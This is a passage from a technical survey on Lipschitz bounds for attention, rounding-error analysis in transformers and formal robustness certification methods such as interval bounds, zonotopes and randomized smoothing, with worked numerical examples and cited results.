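The global bound is correct in every row but uninformative in most, because the output always lies between −10 and 10 and so can't change by more than 20. The pointwise column uses the derivative at a single point, so it isn't a bound, and in the last row it underestimates the change by a factor of about 12 million. The local bound is correct and informative, but it doesn't apply to q below 0.5. A smaller ball gives a tighter bound. For q between 0.9 and 1.1, the sensitivity is at most 6 × 10⁻⁶, so the bound in the first row drops to 6 × 10⁻⁷, a little over twice the true change.

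No proof could give a global bound below 100, because the sensitivity at q = 0 is 100. A smaller bound can hold only over a set of inputs that excludes those near zero.

### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

With a = 100 instead of 10, the sensitivity at q = 0 becomes 10,000. If the inputs can be arbitrarily large, so can the sensitivity. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved this for standard self-attention, where the queries, keys and values all come from the same input vectors.

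Their proof sets one of the input vectors to zero. All its scores are zero, so its attention weights are equal and the output at its position is the plain average of the inputs (apart from a fixed matrix). Moving the zero vector slightly shifts the weights towards some inputs and away from others. This changes the average more when the inputs are more spread out, and the derivative contains their variance. For the three inputs 0, a and −a, with every weight matrix equal to 1, the derivative is 2a²/3 + 1/3, which is 67 for a = 10 and about 6,667 for a = 100. In the two-key example, the sensitivity a² sech²(qa) is exactly the variance of the two values under the weights p and 1 − p.

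Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs under any standard vector norm, and adding constant terms to the queries and keys does not change this. Kim and colleagues then designed a variant of attention that does have a finite constant, using distances instead of dot products.

### What a bounded domain recovers

Most transformers rescale each vector in a *normalisation* step before it enters the attention layer. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The vectors that reach attention therefore lie in a ball whose radius R depends only on the model's weights.

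For n such vectors, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that the Lipschitz constant of one attention head, meaning one of the parallel attention computations in a layer, is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)

Here V is the value matrix, and A combines the query and key matrices with the usual scaling. The bound grows with the square root of the input length. If V and A are identity matrices and R is 10, it is about 11,000 for 1,000 tokens and 22,000 for 4,000 tokens.

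The square root comes from an input on which many positions give nearly all their attention to the same token. If that token moves by a small distance δ, all n outputs move by about δ, so the Euclidean norm of the combined change is about √n δ. Castin and colleagues also prove that this growth is unavoidable. When V is the identity, the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 for every length up to a limit that rises exponentially with R². The quantities they estimate for GPT-2 and BERT put this limit beyond 10⁸⁰ tokens.

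The two results therefore settle the growth rate but not the size of the constant. In the example with identity matrices and 1,000 tokens, the constant is between about 16 and 11,000. Sensitivity is far lower at other inputs of the same length. If all n vectors are identical, it is 1, however long the input.

Castin and colleagues ran passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles through BERT and GPT-2, and computed the sensitivity of individual attention layers at the input vectors the text produced. In BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, sensitivity grew roughly like n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens. At that rate, making a text 16 times longer doubles the sensitivity, while the worst-case rate of √n would quadruple it. They also constructed vectors for which sensitivity did grow like √n, but they chose these directly in the layer's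 input space, so the experiment doesn't show that any text produces them. For the randomly initialised GPT-2, these vectors had to be about 3.6 times as long as those from real text.

In GPT-2 with its trained weights, by contrast, sensitivity on real text could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also had larger vectors after normalisation. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits growth to √n only for a fixed R. Measurements on short passages may therefore understate the sensitivity on long ones by more than the formula suggests.

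### Measuring the largest change at any token

The square root disappears if the change is measured differently. Suppose that each of 1,000 tokens moves by 0.01. The Euclidean norm of the whole change is 0.01 × √1000, or about 0.32, but the largest movement of any single token is still 0.01. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, use this largest movement. If r is the size of the largest token vector, the sensitivity of one head is at most

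‖W_V‖ (1 + σ M r²), with M = 2 ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ / √d

where W_Q, W_K and W_V are the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The number of tokens does not appear. The factor σ measures how sensitive softmax is at this particular input. To find it, divide the attention weights into two groups with totals P and 1 − P, choose the division that makes P(1 − P) as large as possible, and multiply the result by four. σ is 1 when the weight can be split evenly, and it approaches zero when a single token has nearly all of it. In the two-key example σ equals sech²(qa), which falls from 1 at q = 0 to about 8 × 10⁻⁹ at q = 1.

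With σ = 1, the formula holds for every input whose token vectors have size at most r, however long the input is. With σ computed from the observed weights, it describes the sensitivity at one input. Both versions contain r², so they are consistent with the result that attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on an unbounded domain. An earlier length-independent bound grew exponentially with r², and for r = 10 and matrices of norm 1, its exponential factor alone exceeds 10⁸⁶.

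Yudin and colleagues proved a similar result in 2025 for the Euclidean norm, which Budzinskiy and colleagues use in their analysis. It concerns the *Jacobian* of softmax, the matrix of rates at which each weight changes with each score. If s₁ and s₂ are the two largest weights, the norm of this matrix is at most

s₁ (1 − s₁ + s₂)

This bound never exceeds 1/2, because s₂ is at most 1 − s₁. For weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the bound is 0.39 and the exact norm is 0.37. For weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, which is 1/25 of the worst-case value of 1/2. With two keys the bound is exact, and combining it with the sizes of the keys and values reproduces a² sech²(qa) at every q.

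A program can read the two largest weights from a run with almost no computation. But the resulting number is a derivative at one point, and the table above shows how inaccurate a derivative can be over a finite distance. A local certificate therefore has to bound the weights throughout a ball.

### Rounding errors in a single operation

Lipschitz constants, like many certificates, describe the exact function that the weights define and leave out rounding. In the standard model of floating-point arithmetic, the computed result of an addition or multiplication equals the exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most the *unit round-off* u. The value of u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for the 32-bit format FP32 and about 0.004 for the 16-bit format BF16, which is common in machine learning.

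Rounding errors build up in sums. When n numbers are added one after another, a worst-case bound on the error is roughly n × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error from rounding a single result. In BF16, u is 1/256, so n × u reaches 1 at 256 terms, and beyond that the standard bound gives no information. Language models routinely sum thousands of terms, and developers usually have the hardware accumulate them in a more precise format.

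Budzinskiy and colleagues derive bounds of this type for each part of a transformer. The relative error of RMSNorm stays small for every input. LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation, first subtracts the average of the entries. Its error bound can increase by a factor of about √d for a vector of d entries if one entry is around √d times as large as the others. Trained language models often have such outliers. For the 1,600-entry vectors of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, the factor would be 40. In the feed-forward network, most of the error comes from the matrix multiplications.

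Softmax is accurate if its scores are accurate, but it can strongly magnify errors in them. Two scores of 100 give weights of 0.5 each. If one score is 1% too high and the other 1% too low, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. The same relative error in two scores of 1 would change the weights by only half a percentage point.

The bounds can also improve when the analysis uses the actual attention weights. For a million tokens, the general bound on softmax's relative error in FP32 is about 6%, because it allows for an error at each of a million additions. In trained models, most terms in the sum are too small to change the running total. Budzinskiy and colleagues prove that the bound can leave out these additions if it includes a small error for the ignored weight. If 100 tokens carry almost all the weight and the others are tiny, the bound falls to less than 0.001%. The theorem requires the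 largest score to come early in the sum, which is common because trained models tend to give much of their attention to the first few tokens. Like the formula with σ, this result is proved once for all inputs but gives a tight bound only when the attention weights are known.

### How errors grow with depth

A transformer's layers add their attention and feed-forward corrections to a running vector, the *residual stream*. With two corrections per layer, a model of L layers is a chain of 2L blocks of the form x + f(x). If an error of size e enters a block and f has Lipschitz constant K, the error that leaves is at most (1 + K)e, because the original error passes through unchanged and f adds up to Ke. The block's own rounding then contributes a new error. Writing Λ_m for the magnification in block m and Ψ_m for the new error, the total obeys

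e_m ≤ Λ_m e_(m−1) + Ψ_m

The bound for the whole model is a sum in which each new error is multiplied by the magnification factors of every later block. Even if K is only 1, an error at the start of a 96-block model could double 96 times, growing by a factor of about 8 × 10²⁸.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can greatly overstate how much the layers together amplify an error. For example, if one linear map multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next map does the reverse, each has Lipschitz constant 10, so the product rule gives 100 for the pair. But together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. A proof that keeps only one number per layer cannot establish this smaller bound, because it doesn't track the direction of the error.

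Normalisation also affects how errors grow. It divides by the length of the residual stream, so a fixed error matters less when the stream is long. In the simplified model of Budzinskiy and colleagues, the blocks are identical and the stream's length grows at least like m^υ after m blocks. Each magnification factor is then at most 1 + χm^(−υ), where χ increases with the size of the weights. For a model with 96 blocks and χ = 1, the remaining 95 blocks can multiply an error from the first block by the following amounts.

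| Growth of the residual stream | Maximum magnification |
|---|---|
| None (υ = 0) | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| Like the square root of depth (υ = 0.5) | about 5 million |
| In proportion to depth (υ = 1) | 49 |

The same number of layers and the same χ can therefore produce either a manageable bound or an absurd one.

### What happened in GPT-2

Budzinskiy and colleagues compared the theory with measurements on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of two blocks each, or 96 blocks. They ran 100 passages of 1,024 tokens through the trained model and through a version with random weights, in both FP32 and 64-bit arithmetic. They treated the 64-bit results as exact and recorded how far the FP32 results differed from them after each block.

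The norms that determine χ were so large that χ was far above 1. They were 30 to 100 times larger in the trained model than in the random one. Allowing for outliers reduced the gap between the two models, but Budzinskiy and colleagues still describe the worst-case bound as "overly pessimistic and practically vacuous".

The theory partly predicted how the error grows with depth. In the random model, the logarithm of the error grew roughly as depth to the power 0.24, while the theory allowed a power of 0.4. In the trained model, the error grew slowly but exponentially, whereas the theory suggested polynomial growth. Budzinskiy and colleagues think this is because the trained weights vary in size from layer to layer, while the theory assumes identical blocks.

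Testing one hundred passages is not enough to find how large the rounding error would be on the worst possible prompt, so the results don't establish how much of the gap comes from the proof and how much from untested prompts.

### What a loose bound can still explain

The bound for transformers can still give the kind of insight that Wilkinson wanted from his a priori bounds. Its formula relates error growth to the size of the weights and the length of the residual stream, both of which developers can control.

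If a deep model's residual stream grows like the square root of depth, choosing initial weights that divide χ by √(2L) stops the magnification from increasing with the number of layers. For 96 blocks and an original χ of 1, the magnification falls from about 5 million to below 8. GPT-2's developers had already introduced this scaling for the matrices at the end of each block, and it has since become standard. Dividing χ by 2L would control the bound even if the stream did not grow, but Budzinskiy and colleagues note that such small weights make training harder.

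The formula also gave a testable prediction. If the last matrix of every block is multiplied by the same number ξ and the residual stream grows in proportion, the absolute error should grow in proportion too, leaving the relative error unchanged. This happened in the random model. In the trained model, the stream's behaviour changed abruptly somewhere between ξ = 2 and ξ = 5, and the proportional relation broke down there but returned above 5. The bound was far too large to predict the size of the error, but it gave the correct condition for when scaling the weights would matter.

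A loose bound can also help locate fragile layers. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (Baek, 2026) starts from a bound in which each layer contributes its own rounding error multiplied by how much the later layers magnify it. The paper replaces the unknown terms with quantities measured during a run and uses the result as a risk score. In each of 18 GPT-2 runs, the total score correlated positively with the difference between the low-precision model and an FP32 reference. Leaving out the magnification in later layers weakened the correlation in 17 of the 18.

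The score ranked individual layers less well. Baek compared its ranking with one based on how much the output improved when a layer's internal results were replaced with accurate ones. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Even so, the score helped to prevent the worst errors. LayerNorm contains a small constant that prevents division by zero, and increasing this constant makes the calculation more stable. When Baek's program increased it only in the layers that the score singled out, the largest relative error was 0.0031, compared with 0.0085 when it adjusted the same number of randomly chosen layers. The average error hardly changed. The score is only an estimator because it omits constants that the theorem requires.

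### Using the run to decide where precision is needed

If sensitivity varies so much between inputs, a program can save work by measuring it first and using precise arithmetic only where sensitivity is high. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (El arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to simple feed-forward networks. Each neuron computes a sum of products and passes it through an activation function. The sum is sensitive to small errors when large terms nearly cancel. For example, the absolute values of 1,000 and −999 add up to 1,999, but the terms themselves add up to only 1, so small relative errors in the terms can become 1,999 times larger in the result. This ratio is the condition number of the sum. Multiplying it by the condition number of the activation function shows how much relative errors can grow in the neuron's output.

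The program first computes a whole layer in low precision and uses the results to estimate each neuron's condition number. It then recomputes in higher precision only the neurons whose condition number exceeds a chosen threshold. In tests on networks that classify small images of digits and clothing, this often gave a better balance between computation and accuracy than using one precision throughout.

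Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, extend the approach to attention. The name stands for look-ahead mixed precision, because the program decides how accurately to compute a score by considering what softmax will do with it. Suppose that score y_j has a small relative error ε, and let z_j be the corresponding attention weight. The score is off by ε|y_j|, which changes its weight by about z_j(1 − z_j)ε|y_j|. The other weights must change by the same total amount in the opposite direction, since all of them sum to one. LAMP therefore recomputes the score when

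2 z_j (1 − z_j) |y_j| > τ

for a chosen threshold τ. If two keys both have a score of 10, the left-hand side is 5 for each, and with τ = 0.1 the program recomputes both. If the scores are 10 and 0, it is about 0.0009 for the first and zero for the second, and the program recomputes neither. The largest score is not automatically the one that needs the most care.

In tests on GPT-2 XL, the program computed the scores in simulated low precision and recomputed the selected ones in FP32. Budzinskiy and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, to compare the model's next-token probabilities with those of a model that used FP32 throughout.

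| Share of scores recomputed | Reduction in divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 12-fold |
| 1.6% | 83-fold |
| 7.6% | 385-fold |

The improvement depended on which scores were recomputed. In another comparison, recomputing 0.9% of the scores with LAMP made BF16 accumulation about as accurate as a format with three more bits of precision. Recomputing the same number of randomly chosen scores had no effect. Choosing the scores whose sums had the worst condition numbers did not help either, because softmax may give those scores almost no weight.

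LAMP does not produce a certificate, because its formula ignores terms proportional to the square of the error and uses weights from the low-precision pass, which could be wrong. To turn the rule into a proved bound, a program would have to compute ranges guaranteed to contain the ignored terms and the exact weights. The experiments only simulated low-precision accumulation, so they can't show whether the method saves time. Budzinskiy and colleagues know of no current processors that support it. The full rule also needs all the softmax weights at once, while the fastest attention programs process the scores in blocks and never store them together. A relaxed rule that avoids the sum in softmax's denominator was almost as accurate in preliminary tests.

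## How is a certificate computed around one input?

To compute a local certificate, a verifier goes through the model layer by layer, computing a set that provably contains every value that layer can output for inputs in the ball. It uses sets because the ball contains infinitely many inputs, so the model cannot be run on each one. If the property holds everywhere in the final set, it holds for every input in the ball. The methods differ mainly in the shapes of these sets, and the more precise shapes usually take longer to compute.

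### The local robustness problem

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first method of this kind for transformers. They consider a classifier that reads a sentence and gives one score to "positive" and another to "negative". Suppose that it correctly assigns the sentence X₀ to class c. The embeddings at some chosen positions may each move by up to ε, and the rest stay fixed. The smallest margin over all permitted inputs X is

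δ(ε) = min [ y_c(X) − y_other(X) ]

If δ(ε) is positive, no permitted change alters the answer.

Computing δ(ε) exactly is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known method is fast in every case. A verifier instead looks for a positive lower bound on δ(ε), using binary search to find the largest ε for which it can find one. This ε is the *certified radius*. The true radius, which is the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, is at least as large. The distance to any input that changes the answer is an upper bound on the true radius.

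### Intervals and the softmax

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, runs the model in interval arithmetic. This takes little more compute than running the model twice, but it suffers from the dependency problem.

In a softmax, this problem can decide whether a certificate exists. Suppose that a query attends to two keys, with scores s₁ in [5, 15] and s₂ in [−15, −5]. The first key's weight is

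exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

The numerator lies between e⁵ and e¹⁵, and the denominator between e⁵ + e⁻¹⁵ and e¹⁵ + e⁻⁵. Dividing the smallest numerator by the largest denominator gives 0.00005, and dividing the largest by the smallest gives 22,026. This range is correct but far too wide, since a weight can't exceed 1. The upper bound is so large because the calculation lets s₁ equal 15 in the numerator and 5 in the denominator at the same time.

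Dividing both parts of the fraction by exp(s₁) gives an equivalent formula in which s₁ appears once:

1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁))

The difference s₂ − s₁ lies in [−30, −10], so the weight lies in [0.99995, 1].

Now let the two keys have the values 1 and −1, and suppose the model answers "positive" when the attention output is above zero. If the first weight is p, the output is 2p − 1. With the second formula, a verifier can prove that the output is at least 0.9999, which certifies the answer. With the first formula, even a verifier that cuts the range off at 1 can prove only that the output is above −0.9999, so it can't certify the answer. The model, the ball and the score ranges are the same in both cases.

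With more keys, the weight of key i is 1 / Σ exp(s_j − s_i), where the sum runs over all keys j. The verification library boundlab uses this form. It gives the exact range of each weight when the scores vary independently, but an attention output combines several weights, which can't all take their worst values at once.

For example, let three keys have the values −1, 0 and 2, and let each score lie in [−1, 1]. Each weight then ranges from 0.063 to 0.787, and the minimum output is −0.574. Bounding each weight separately gives a looser bound of −0.66, because it combines the first key's largest weight with the third key's smallest. These can't occur together, since the first requires the second score to be −1 and the other requires it to be 1. If the rest of the model adds 0.6 to this output to form the margin, the looser bound gives −0.06 and no certificate, while the true minimum gives 0.026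 and a certificate.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi proved that a program can find this minimum quickly. At the minimum, every score is at one end of its range. When the keys are sorted by value, those up to some cut-off have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. Only the cut-off is unknown, so 512 keys require 513 trials instead of 2⁵¹². They also proved that no method can give a tighter bound from the score ranges alone, so any improvement requires information about how the scores move together.

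### Linear bounds through attention

A program can keep such information by bounding each number with a formula instead of a range. Suppose x and y lie in [−1, 1], and one layer computes u = x + y and v = x − y. Interval arithmetic bounds both u and v by [−2, 2], so it bounds u + v by [−4, 4]. Substituting the formulas gives u + v = 2x, which lies in [−2, 2].

Where a layer isn't linear, the program needs one linear function that stays below it and another that stays above. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and later weights by values, and both factors can vary. Shi and colleagues bound each product xy with planes. If x_lo and y_lo are the lower ends of the ranges, then (x − x_lo)(y − y_lo) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

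xy ≥ y_lo x + x_lo y − x_lo y_lo

A similar argument gives a plane above the product. For the softmax, the method bounds the exponential with straight lines, adds up the bounds, bounds the reciprocal of the total and applies the rule for products again.

The program ends with a linear lower bound on the margin in terms of the input. Suppose it is 0.7 + 3a − 4b, where a and b are the changes to two entries of an embedding. The vector (3, −4) has Euclidean length 5, so a change of length at most 0.1 can lower the bound by at most 0.5. The margin therefore stays at or above 0.2, and the verifier issues a certificate.

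Computing the bounds takes a lot of computation because attention connects every position to every other, so substituting backwards through all the layers requires a number of matrices that grows with the square of the sentence length. Shi and colleagues carry the bounds forwards through attention, as functions of the perturbed embeddings only, and work backwards elsewhere. On a scaled-down model, this took about 26 seconds, compared with 140 for working backwards throughout, and gave almost the same radius. Working forwards throughout took 12 seconds but shrank the radius by more than a third.

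They tested models of one to three layers on Yelp reviews, changing one word's embedding at a time. They also tried every word in the vocabulary at each position to find the nearest one that changed the model's answer. The table gives average Euclidean distances.

| Layers | Certified radius, intervals | Certified radius, linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
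| 2 | 0.0000002 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

At three layers, linear bounds certify a radius about 100 million times larger than intervals do. But their radius shrinks with depth, from about half the distance to the nearest such word to 7% of it. Some of that decline probably comes from the verifier, because that distance barely changes. The deeper models could also be more sensitive to vectors that correspond to no word, which this search would not find.

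### Zonotopes

A *zonotope* is a set of points that extends from a centre along several directions, called generators. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* describes each point as the centre plus the sum of the generators, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Different quantities in the network can share these multipliers, so the verifier can record that they vary together.

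In the two-key example, suppose that both scores depend on the same multiplier e:

s₁ = 10 + 5e, s₂ = −10 + 5e

The separate ranges are still [5, 15] and [−15, −5], but the difference s₂ − s₁ is now exactly −20, so the first weight is within about two billionths of 1. With the intervals alone, it could have been as low as 0.99995.

A linear layer turns a zonotope into another zonotope with no loss of precision. A product is harder, because multiplying 1 + e₁ by 1 + e₂ produces the term e₁e₂, which no zonotope can represent. The verifier replaces this term with a new multiplier e₃, independent of the other two. Each attention layer makes many such replacements, so the verifier must merge multipliers to save memory, which loses information. Polynomial zonotopes keep some of the product terms. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*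 (2026) uses these zonotopes to bound the difference between two softmax outputs without treating the outputs as independent.

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a zonotope method. DeepT extends the classical zonotope to perturbations measured in the Euclidean norm or by the sum of absolute changes, and it uses the constraint that softmax weights add up to one. If separate calculations put two weights in [0.3, 0.8] and [0.1, 0.9], the constraint narrows the second range to [0.2, 0.7]. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) later used the same constraint to tighten linear bounds for transformers that read text in images.

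Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT's average certified radii are 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. But Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that DeepT is notably faster than linear bounds computed backwards but doesn't certify more. The two comparisons may concern different versions of Shi's method, since the faster version gives up some precision.

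### Splitting the problem

When a bound is inconclusive, the verifier can use *branch and bound*, which divides the problem into parts and computes a bound for each. Suppose we want to prove that x − x² + 0.1 is positive for every x in [0, 1]. Its true minimum is 0.1, but interval arithmetic on the whole range gives a lower bound of −0.9. On the quarter from 0.5 to 0.75, the bound is 0.5 − 0.5625 + 0.1, or about 0.04, so the claim holds there. The bounds on the first two quarters are also positive. The bound on the last quarter is negative, and that quarter needs two more rounds of splitting. The range is then covered by six pieces, each with a positive bound, which proves the claim.

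For simple networks, a verifier that keeps splitting the input region will eventually find either a proof or a counterexample. But cutting each of 256 input coordinates in half produces 2²⁵⁶ parts, so many verifiers split the ranges of individual neurons instead. A ReLU neuron passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. It is therefore linear on each side of zero, and splitting there removes that neuron's approximation error. Softmax has no such point, but *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends the method to smooth functions by choosing both which neurons to split and where to split them.

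The extra precision takes much longer to compute. On small attention models, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's method took less than a tenth of a second per trial, while branch and bound took between 268 and 395 seconds.

In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) made exact verification possible by replacing softmax with *sparsemax*, a similar function made of linear pieces, and giving the whole problem to an optimisation program. Their models warn drivers who are about to leave their lane. The transformers were generally more accurate than simpler networks of similar size, but tended to be less robust. The result applies only to sparsemax models, though they found these performed about as well as the softmax versions.

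### What verifiers can certify now

Recent progress on text models has come largely from better planes for the products in attention. Besides the lower plane that Shi and colleagues use, the upper ends of the ranges give another:

xy ≥ y_hi x + x_hi y − x_hi y_hi

When x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the original plane is −x − y − 1 and the alternative is x + y − 1. At the point (1, 1), where the product is 1, the original gives −3 and the alternative gives 1. At (−1, −1), the two values swap. The better choice depends on where in the ball the model comes closest to changing its answer, which nobody knows in advance.

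Any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid bound. Huang and colleagues use gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks, to find the averages that give the highest margin. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the same family of planes differently. In one of its examples, the original planes gave a negative margin, but the search raised it above zero after about 800 steps, so the earlier failure was due to a limit of the proof rather than a fault in the model.

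The table gives results for these methods, with the earlier method's results in brackets. In the text models, the verifier perturbs one embedding. In the image models, it lets every pixel change by up to the stated amount, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source | Model | Perturbation | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 3 layers, Yelp reviews | Euclidean norm | Mean radius 0.142 (0.130) | Up to 100 s per attempt (21 s) |
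| Liu and colleagues | 6 layers, film reviews | Sum of absolute changes | Radius up to 3.6 times larger | 974 s on average (11 s) |
| Liu and colleagues | TinyBERT, 4 layers, film reviews | Sum of absolute changes | Radius up to about 2.7 times larger | 281 s on average (4 s) |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | Small attention model, digits 0 and 1 | 0.05 per pixel | 26.0% certified (0.2%) | Under 0.1 s in small tests |
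| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | Small attention model, all ten digits | 0.02 per pixel | 12.9% certified (3.3%) | Under 0.1 s in small tests |

Huang and colleagues' times are for a single value of ε, and finding a radius takes about 15 attempts, whereas Liu and colleagues' times cover the whole search. Liu and colleagues also tested a fast rule that picks one of the two planes for each product. On the six-layer models, this rule was at most about 20% slower than the original method and gave radii up to 1.8 times larger.

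The studies on text report radii. A certified fraction is the share of inputs whose radius is at least some ε chosen in advance. A larger average radius doesn't guarantee a higher certified fraction at the ε that matters for an application.

These models are very small. The largest in the table has six layers, while GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, has 48. Many of the text models also leave out the division by the standard deviation in layer normalisation, because dividing makes the bounds looser. Longer sequences are also harder to certify. In tests on artificial attention problems, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi certified 18% of cases with four keys, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32 or more.

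Developers can also train a network to be easier to certify by adding the verifier's bound to the training loss. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the best current methods use interval bounds for this, even though these bounds are loose. The resulting networks generally perform much worse on ordinary inputs than conventionally trained ones.

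### What happens after retraining

A certificate applies to one set of weights. Retraining changes the function the model computes, so every local certificate has to be recomputed. The method may certify far fewer inputs for the new model, even if the model's accuracy is the same.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* measured this on small image classifiers, not transformers. For each of two datasets, Le and Cao trained ten networks that differed only in the *random seed*, the number that determines the initial weights and other random choices in training. They ran a leading verifier on the same 100 images for every network, for up to five minutes per image. The networks trained on handwritten digits had almost identical accuracy, averaging about 99.5% with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At one perturbation size, the verifier certified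 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks.

Certified fractions also varied among networks that detect frost in images of Mars, usually with a standard deviation of 5 or 6 percentage points and at most 11.8. Part of this variation could come from testing on only 100 images. That alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points if each of the ten networks had a true certified fraction near one half.

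Le and Cao tested whether seeds that give good results on some images also do so on others. They split the images into two halves and compared each network's results on them. For the digit networks, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.97, so some seeds did produce networks that were easier to certify. For the Mars networks, it fell as low as 0.31, so choosing the seed with the best score on one set of images may bring little benefit on another.

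An image counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time, so the experiment can't separate differences in robustness from differences in how hard the networks are to verify. Either way, a developer can't assume that a retrained model will keep its predecessor's certified fraction. A certificate for a particular network is still valid for that network.

There is weak evidence that transformers vary too. Huang and colleagues trained new models with the same design as Shi and colleagues' and used the earlier method as their baseline. For three-layer models on Yelp reviews, that method's average radius was 0.130, compared with 0.072 in Shi and colleagues' 2020 results. For one-layer models it was 0.307, compared with 0.483. The two groups used different sentences and positions, which could account for much of the difference.

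### Perturbed vectors and replaced words

An attacker who types text can only replace one token with another, so they can't move an embedding by 0.07 in an arbitrary direction, and the new token's embedding may be far away. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around a word may contain few meaningful words. The other vectors in the ball can make a certificate harder to obtain, because one of them may change the answer even if no word in the ball does.

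When only one word can change, it is simpler to run the model on every possible replacement. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a speed of 1,000 sentences per second, this takes half a minute and shows whether any replacement at that position changes the answer, apart from rounding error. Shi and colleagues used such a search to find the nearest word that changed the answer. In the three-layer Yelp model, that word was at an average distance of 1.09, and no closer word changed the answer. The certificate guaranteed the answer for all vectors, not just those of words, up to a distance of 0.072.

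Certificates become more useful when many words can change together. If each of 20 words has four synonyms, the sentence has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions. Running them all at the same speed would take about 3,000 years. A verifier can instead draw a region around the embeddings of each word and its synonyms, and try to certify all combinations in one calculation. Bonaert and colleagues did this for long sequences, allowing any synonym to replace each word. They report a high success rate on sequences where checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer.

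*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that certificates for perturbed embeddings cover only substitutions, whereas an attacker can combine substitutions with insertions, deletions and swaps. Inserting or deleting a word shifts the positions of all later words, and swapping two words can move the embeddings at both positions a long way.

### Randomized smoothing

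The methods so far analyse the inside of the model. *Randomized smoothing* only needs to run the model, so it is practical for much larger ones, but its certificate applies to a modified version of the model. This *smoothed* model runs the original on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and let p be the probability that the original model answers A on a noisy copy of x. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if p is above one half, the smoothed model answers A everywhere within Euclidean distance

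R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.977 becomes about 2. In the proof, the worst possible original model with the same p has a flat boundary between its answers, and the input moves straight towards it. Moving by a distance r then lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by r/σ, so A keeps its majority until r reaches R.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from samples. Suppose the model answers A on all of 1,000 noisy copies. If p were below 0.9931, the chance of this would be less than one in 1,000, so p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.46, or about 1.23. Using 100,000 copies with no disagreement would increase it to only about 1.91.

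The confidence level refers to the sampling. Someone who certifies 1,000 inputs should allow for about one false certificate on average, whereas a correctly implemented sound verifier produces none. The certificate covers only the smoothed model, and the original could give a different answer even on x. The operator therefore has to deploy the smoothed version, which runs the model many times per answer and is usually less accurate because of the noise.

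For text, random changes to the words can replace Gaussian noise. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites SAFER, which substitutes random synonyms, and another method that masks random words.

A count shows how masking can produce a certificate. Take a 20-word sentence and hide all but two words, chosen at random. There are 190 possible pairs, and any given word appears in 19 of them, so an attacker who replaces one word can change at most 10% of the votes. If A has at least 65%, it keeps at least 55% and wins, whatever the new word is. Two replaced words affect up to 37 of the 190 pairs, so A then needs more than 69.5%. A program can run all 190 versions, so this certificate doesn't depend on sampling. Longer texts with more visible words have too many combinations to run them all. The model also has to judge the sentence from two words at a time, so it will often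 miss a meaning that depends on three or more.

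## Can a deployed model be certified one input at a time?

A developer who can't prove in advance that a model behaves acceptably on every input can still build a system that behaves acceptably, by checking each input when it arrives. The system returns the model's output if a sound checker issues a certificate, and otherwise uses a fallback. The worked examples below concern the memory that language models use while generating text, where the fallback is an exact calculation that takes more compute.

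### Why the combined system is acceptable everywhere

Let f be the model, r the fallback, and φ(x, y) the claim that y is an acceptable output for input x. The combined system is

g(x) = f(x) if the checker passes at x
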